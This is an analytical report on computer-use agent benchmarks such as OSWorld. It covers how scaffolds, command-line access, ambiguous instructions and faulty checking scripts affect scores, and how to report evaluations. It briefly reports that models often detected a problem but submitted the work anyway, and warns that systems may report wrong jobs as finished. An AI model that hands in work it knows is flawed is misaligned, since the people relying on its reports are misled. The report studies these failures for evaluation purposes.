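| 30 April 2026 | 73.1 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 5.2 | 19 |
| 7 August 2026 | 86.0 | 80.4 | 90.2 | 4.2 | 30 |

Whether the effect of scaffolding has faded on this benchmark depends on how the advantage of a framework is measured. In percentage points, it has shrunk to a quarter of what it was, but a model that already completes 86 per cent of the tasks has only 14 points left to gain. As a share of the remaining failures, the advantage was 30 per cent at both the start and the end, with lower values in between.

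Points are the right measure for an office manager, who wants to know how many more jobs will get done. The share of failures is a better indicator of whether scaffolds still supply something the models lack, but it becomes less reliable when scores are high, because some of the remaining failures may come from faulty checking scripts.

The comparison is rough for other reasons. The best framework seldom uses the best general model, and the leaderboard doesn't list the model inside the current leader, Intelligence-Indeed Agent. Every framework in the table could also run code through a separate channel. Most entries come from a single run, and scores can move by several points when a team repeats its test.

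The board also assigns model types inconsistently, listing one version of ByteDance's UI-TARS as a general model and its successor as a specialised one. XLANG Lab credited UI-TARS with a score of 40.0 per cent in 2025, but that score apparently now belongs to a ByteDance entry marked as general, which is why the specialised column starts lower.

### The same model with and without a framework

A few models appear on the board both alone and inside a framework. With 100 steps, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0 per cent alone and 56.0 per cent in Agent S2.5, the simpler predecessor of Agent S3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with 100 steps, scored 72.1 per cent alone and 81.5 per cent in a framework called Pointer Agent. The gain was 33 points for o3 and 9 for Sonnet 4.6. The frameworks cut o3's failure rate by 43 per cent and Sonnet 4.6's by 34 per cent, a much smaller difference.

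Pointer Agent had a code channel, which Agent S2.5 lacked, so the newer model may also have had the more powerful scaffold. Two pairs with different scaffolds can't establish a trend, but a strong model released in 2026 still gained a good deal from its scaffold.

Two models on the board were also run in the same two frameworks. In Agent S3, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 62.6. In UiPath's Screen Agent, with a budget of 50 steps, they scored 64.4 and 53.6. Opus 4.5 led by about 3 points in Agent S3 and 11 in Screen Agent. UiPath submitted its two results three months apart and may have improved the framework in between, which would have helped Opus.

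With 100 steps, Opus 4.5 scores between 66.0 and 76.3 per cent across the frameworks on the leaderboard, so the choice of framework matters about as much as the choice between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scores 69.9 per cent in the version of Agent S3 that picks the best of ten attempts. Someone who compared that score with Opus 4.5's from a single Agent S3 attempt would wrongly rank GPT-5 higher.

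The public results don't include a clean reversal, in which one model beats another when both run alone but loses when both run in the same framework. The clearest reversals in computer use come from changes in instructions and settings. Claude overtook GPT-5 on Salesforce tasks when both received demonstrations, and turning on reasoning moved GPT-5.5 from behind Qwen3.8 to far ahead of it. The leaderboard may lack a reversal only because few teams have submitted several models in the same framework.

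### Has training replaced the scaffold?

One explanation for the shrinking lead of frameworks is that developers have trained their models to do what engineers used to build frameworks to do. Grounding is the best example. In July 2025, XLANG Lab observed that frameworks could greatly improve reasoning models not trained specifically for computer use, such as o3.

On the leaderboard, o3 scored 23.0 per cent alone with a budget of 100 steps, and 42.4 per cent with only 15 steps when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds positions on the screen. Poor clicking was holding o3 back, and extra steps didn't make up for it. A model that learns to click accurately no longer needs a separate model to find positions, so this part of the scaffold's advantage disappears.

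There are signs that this has happened. In 2024, the first OSWorld paper found inaccurate clicks in most of the failures it examined. Two years later, the OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that the main failures no longer come from basic control of the screen. In April 2026 the specialised model Holo3, running alone and without a code channel, scored 80.4 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, higher than any framework on the leaderboard at the time. Its 2-point lead over the best framework is uncertain because its two runs varied so much, but it had at least caught up.

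Models have also begun to work through code without a dedicated coding agent like Agent S3's. On OSWorld 2.0, terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions, although the harness offered no separate coding tool. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the visible interface. A framework that adds a code channel to GPT-5.5 would therefore give it a way of working that it already uses.

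Planning scaffolds may also be getting less useful, since GPT-5 did better once Agent S3's developers removed the separate manager. Starace's GAIA results suggest the opposite, but the models tested had their private reasoning switched off.

Models still lack other things that scaffolds provide. Every model whose behaviour OSWorld 2.0 analysed spent less than 7 per cent of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The models often detected a problem but submitted the work anyway. They also lost details they had read early in a task. A checker and a written record are meant to prevent these failures. Qwen 3.7-Plus did better on this benchmark with LongHorizon-Harness, which supplies both, although the harness also added a command line.

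The need for such help grows with the length of the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. A scaffold's advantage could therefore fade on short tasks and remain large on long ones. Opus showed a similar pattern on GAIA, where it depended on its scaffold at the harder level but hardly at all at the easier one.

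Scaffolding can also work outside any single attempt, by choosing among several. On OSWorld-Verified, choosing among ten attempts removed about a fifth of GPT-5's failures in Agent S3. It did about the same for Opus 4.5, which rose from 66.0 to 72.6 per cent with help from GPT-5. A better model will need another attempt less often, but the scaffold still has to provide it.

### How widely the training carries over

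If training has replaced part of the scaffold, it may have done so only for the kind of task that developers practised on. The two OSWorld benchmarks give a reason to suspect this. Four models scored within about 3 points of each other on OSWorld-Verified, all running alone:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 21.5 |
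| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 41.5 |

Sonnet scores lowest of the four models on the short tasks but almost twice as high as the others on the long ones. The other developers may have trained more narrowly on short tasks. Sonnet also had advantages in the harness, since it used Anthropic's own tool at the highest level of reasoning, while Qwen ran with reasoning off and MiniMax had a tighter limit on reply length. The table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but either would be a reason not to treat a bare score on short tasks as a measure of general ability.

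Programming offers a cleaner test of narrow training. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined public models that developers had trained on recordings of agents solving SWE-bench tasks. These tasks involve fixing reported problems in real software, and nearly half of those in the benchmark's main edition come from one project, Django, a toolkit for building websites.

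The researchers wrote new tasks from Django's code. A model had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-complete function, or find and repair a broken one. They ran the tasks without a scaffold to isolate what training had changed. The trained models improved little or not at all, even though the benchmark draws on Django more than any other project. If the recordings had taught general skill with a large codebase, it should have shown up there.

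They may have learned mostly the routine of a SWE-bench agent, such as how to search the files and submit a change in the expected form. A model trained this way would need less scaffolding on SWE-bench and its bare score there would rise, without much change in how well it writes code elsewhere. These results don't include the same experiment on OSWorld's desktop programs, but it would be easy to design. Researchers could give models trained on recordings of desktop work unfamiliar tasks in LibreOffice and measure how much a scaffold still adds.

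## Whether the scores measure computer use at all

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 did most of its work through code, files and direct calls to programs. That counts as computer use if the term means getting work done on a computer by any method, rather than only by operating a graphical interface.

Using a terminal is an unfair aid if a test is meant to measure graphical skill, but it is a normal way to get work done. Xie and colleagues meant OSWorld to cover both graphical and command-line work, so its scores mix the two abilities and don't show how much each contributed.

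### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and estimated that about 15 per cent of its tasks need only a terminal. In one of these, a user asks for help forcing a frozen word processor to quit from the command line. One reviewer sorted every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample.

In a further 30 per cent of tasks, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. One such task is to fill each blank cell in a block of 120 spreadsheet cells with the value from the cell above. A few lines of Python can do this, and a model loses no marks under the checking script for skipping the menus.

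A bare model can also avoid the graphical interface, because it can open a terminal and its replies in OSWorld's own format are already Python. Unless the tester filters the replies, the model could include Python that edits a file directly. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, in a setup without code tools, install two Python packages for handling tables to gather contact details from a set of documents. Epoch AI didn't count how often this happened, but a tester can't assume that a model without a scaffold is using the graphical interface.

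The review's percentages put a limit on how much scripting could explain. Suppose a system solves every task in the 45 per cent that need little or no clicking. If its total score is *S*, its success rate *g* on the other 55 per cent must be at least

*g* = (*S* − 0.45) / 0.55

For a total score of 60 per cent, *g* could be as low as 27 per cent. For Claude Fable 5's 86.0 per cent, the minimum is about 75 per cent, or 70 if the model also got every impossible task right and all of those were in the second group. A middling OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence of graphical skill, but the best current scores would be hard to reach without a lot of it. The calculation assumes that the review's percentages still hold, though newer models may have found scripts for tasks that the reviewers thought needed the screen.

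Some models with fairly high scores seem to be weak at clicking. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge every step of each attempt, after finding that it agreed with people 94 per cent of the time about which subgoals were complete. This let them calculate how often each kind of action made progress.

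MiniMax M3, which scored 75.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, completed only 28.9 per cent of these tasks. Just 39 per cent of its clicks made progress, compared with 78 per cent of its keyboard actions. Claude Opus 5's score fell less, from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent, and 89 per cent of its clicks made progress.

The new tasks are longer and use rarer programs and unfamiliar versions of Linux, so weak clicking can't fully explain MiniMax's drop. But Wang and colleagues saw the model repeatedly miss basic targets, such as the button that closes a window. A mismatch between the model and the harness could also cause such misses. Whatever the cause, a buyer who saw only the 75.2 per cent score would have had no warning of these problems.

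### The same tasks by screen and by command

Researchers can separate the two abilities by setting the same tasks for agents that use the screen and agents that use the command line. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CUA-Lite's) did this with 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs. Every agent got the same instructions, starting files and checking scripts. The screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents had to make their changes through a published collection of commands for each program, and the prompt told them not to edit files directly.

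| Model | Screen (%) | Commands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2 |

GPT-5.4 leads Sonnet by 10 points when using the screen, but the top three models are nearly tied when using commands. Their ranking on one ability does little to predict their ranking on the other.

Models scored low with commands mostly because many of the commands they needed didn't exist. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the conditions that the checking scripts tested. When the researchers added the missing commands, the best command-line score rose from 48.2 to 69.3 per cent. They treat the higher figure as an upper bound because they had used the checking scripts to decide what to add.

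*GUI vs. CLI* took its starting tasks from *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark that gave its command-line agent more freedom. There, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write its own Python scripts and terminal commands. It passed 67.2 per cent of 343 tasks this way, at 141 seconds per task, compared with 73.0 per cent and 622 seconds through the screen. Some users might accept the lower pass rate to have the work finished in less than a quarter of the time. The gap in pass rates is much smaller than in *GUI vs. CLI*, but the two benchmarks use different sets of tasks, so the freedom to write scripts may not be the only reason.

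A benchmark author can also decide the winner by choosing the tasks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks picked to suit the command line, and every command-line agent beat every screen agent. On the tasks involving several apps, no screen agent succeeded more than 11 per cent of the time. Tasks that suit the command line do exist, but a hand-picked set can't show how common they are in people's work.

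### Freelance projects and users' own requests

Taking tasks from real work makes it harder to favour one way of doing them. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for freelance clients, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version.

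In October 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of the projects with a command-line setup and 0.8 per cent with a computer-use setup. The difference is about two projects, four against two, and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had people compare the systems' work in pairs, whether or not it was good enough for a client. GPT-5 scored 436.7 Elo points with the command line and 431.6 with computer use, so the command-line version would win about 51 comparisons in 100.

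The setups also differed in their tools, not only in their access to a screen. The computer-use version had a terminal and a file editor, while the command-line version had tools for generating images, speech and video. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models couldn't yet take full advantage of a computer-use environment, but two projects and two different toolkits are weak evidence for that. The results show much more clearly that GPT-5 failed at more than 98 per cent of the projects in both setups, though newer models may do far better.

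In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users choose their own tasks. Two anonymous agents attempt each task on identical machines. The user watches the recordings, picks the better attempt and says whether each one was correct. The researchers kept 2,201 of these votes.

CoAct-1, an agent that writes code as well as clicking, had scored 60.1 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 43.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. On users' requests in the study, however, Sonnet 4 working through the screen was correct 52.0 per cent of the time and CoAct-1 only 41.8 per cent. CoAct-1 was competitive on technical jobs such as debugging. On everyday requests it often used code when clicking would have worked better, and its mistakes were hard for users to see in the recording.

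But CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its 95 per cent range of about 33 to 51 per cent overlaps with Sonnet's 47 to 57. It also runs on OpenAI's o3, so the comparison is between two models as well as two ways of working. The researchers also removed requests that didn't suit a graphical interface, probably including some that a coding agent handles best. The reversal is a good reason not to assume that skill at scripting OSWorld's tasks carries over to everyday requests, but it doesn't show that coding makes agents worse.

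### Guessing what the user meant

Many OSWorld instructions leave the model to guess what the user wants. One task is to align the first text box on slide 3 to the right, on slide 4 to the centre and on slide 5 to the left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to groups. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the best guess was clear, and the other thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous. The expected answer is to align the text in the top box of each group, so a model could know how to use Impress and still fail by guessing wrong.

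In Computer Agent Arena, agents could ask the user questions instead of guessing. Those that asked once or twice won most often, while those that asked nothing or asked too much did worse. These are only correlations. OSWorld has no user to answer questions, so an agent can't score higher by asking a good one.

The tasks also keep changing. The repairs of July 2025 affected most of the instructions, and about another 10 per cent had changed by the time of the review. Roughly 10 per cent of tasks depend on live websites. For one hotel search, the checking script looks for elements at exact places in the travel site's code, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass. A score may rise from one year to the next because the model improved or because the tasks became easier, so the fairest comparisons are between systems tested on the same version at about the same time.

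This also affects the comparison with people. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt the original 2024 tasks, and the students completed 72.36 per cent of them, with a median time of just under two minutes. Several current models score higher, but this doesn't show that they use computers better than people do. The students hadn't used the programs before, so their score describes capable beginners. They also worked on the tasks before the repairs, and some of their failures probably came from faulty checking scripts.

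The students' scores also varied much less across categories than the models' did. The students completed between 70 and 75 per cent of the tasks in every category, while GPT-4o, given the screenshot and accessibility tree, solved 42 per cent of the operating-system tasks and 6 per cent of the office tasks. A model with the same average score as people could still be far better than them at commands and far worse at spreadsheets.

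The human score sets an upper limit only on how often ambiguity led to a failure, because a person can guess correctly what an ambiguous instruction means. Ambiguity could therefore affect more than 28 per cent of the tasks, the maximum that Epoch AI infers from that score.

### When the checker is wrong

The review also found serious errors in about 10 per cent of the tasks. Some checking scripts are too strict. When asked for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, the model fails unless it sets both times to noon, which isn't in the instruction. Other scripts are too lenient. When a user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big, the script accepts any smaller zoom level, even one that makes the sheet unreadable.

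Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured one side of the problem by reviewing 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
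| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

In total, 15.3 per cent of the failures were wrongly recorded, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 22 per cent. Most of these errors were cases where acceptable work was rejected. On AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the live web, the agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

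Two language models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people rechecked 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The rechecked attempts were hard to judge, and one reviewer found errors in 8 per cent of them while another found errors in 20 per cent. Dong and colleagues did not review any attempts recorded as successes, so their results can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low or too high.

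They didn't break the errors down by type of harness either, so it isn't known whether the errors affect bare and scaffolded systems equally. Broken tasks should affect both about equally. If 10 per cent of the tasks are impossible to pass, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 9, but the order stays the same. Wrongly rejected work is more worrying because the rejection may depend on how the system did the task.

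*GUI vs. CLI* gives a reason to expect this. Its command-line agents sometimes created the right object but failed the check because it had the wrong name or default setting, which the program's menus would have filled in automatically. Sometimes the name matters and the failure is deserved, but if the user wouldn't care, the agent has been penalised for using the command line. Suppose two systems each complete 80 per cent of the tasks, one by clicking and the other by script. If the checker rejects 5 per cent of the first system's good work and 15 per cent of the second's, they will score 76 and 68 per cent.

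A lenient checker can have the opposite effect. If a task requires a particular method, a script that skips the method but produces the right file may still pass. To find out which effect is larger, a tester can have people review a sample of each system's passes and failures without telling them which system did the work. The reviewers will need the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of the two language models found 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

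Even when a task is correctly marked as failed, the score doesn't show which ability was missing. Of the 122 genuine failures, the researchers attributed only 14 per cent to carrying out actions, including clicking in the wrong place, 35 per cent to planning, and 39 per cent to poor checking or ignoring what happened on the screen. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same. These shares are rough because the reviewers agreed only moderately about causes, but a low score on these benchmarks often has little to do with the ability to click in the right place.

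### Which test for which purpose

To rank models by graphical skill, a tester should run each model in a thin loop with its own action format. Telling the models to avoid the terminal may not be enough, given what Sonnet 4 did without code tools, so the tester should also search the logs for commands and scripts, or choose tasks where they don't help. To rank models by how much work they can get done, the tester should give all of them a terminal. If two models score close together on either test, the tester should try them in a second harness before ranking one above the other.

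To grade task difficulty, the tester needs a bare setup, at least one scaffolded setup, and systems that succeed reasonably often at every level. Marking which tasks a script could solve also helps. If level 4 contains fewer of those tasks than level 3, the step up will be much harder for a model that usually writes code than for one that clicks, and the tester could mistake a change in the type of work for a change in difficulty.

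Forecasting how a system will do in an office requires testing the actual product with the company's own manual and a sample of its real requests. Staff should word the requests as they normally would and answer any questions the system asks. The score should come from single attempts unless the office could, in practice, run several and choose among them. Someone also has to check the jobs the system reports as finished, because a wrong invoice that looks right may cost more than a failure the system reports. The report should include the time this checking takes.

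To put an upper limit on risk, testers need to build the strongest setup they can, allowing many attempts and any method of completing the task, as in METR's guidance on elicitation. Their report should state how much effort they put into improving the system and whether its score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, the final score is a poor guide to the most the model can do.

Whatever the purpose, readers need to know six things about the setup to interpret the score:

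- The full prompt, including any tips about particular programs, websites or tasks.
- What the model saw, including the screenshot size, any added text or tags, and how many earlier screenshots the harness kept.
- Every tool the model could use, and how many of its successes relied on code.
- The step budget and what counted as a step. On OSWorld-Pro, Kimi K3 averaged only 42 steps per task but wrote over five times as much text as Claude Opus 5 did in 76. Wang and colleagues suspect that it packed several actions into each step.
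- The number of attempts at each task, and how the final one was chosen if there were several.
- The cost per attempt and per confirmed success, which Dong and colleagues recommend reporting together with the prices used.

Cost can be more useful to a buyer than the score. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of OSWorld-Pro's tasks, at 74.4 and 74.8 per cent, but Luna's tokens cost 51 cents per task and Sol's cost $9.56. That works out to about 69 cents per completed task for Luna and $12.78 for Sol.

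Dong and colleagues also want testers to publish which versions of the operating system, programs and scaffold software they used. For OSWorld, the version of the task files matters just as much, because two teams using different versions could report scores on the "same" task after giving their models different instructions.
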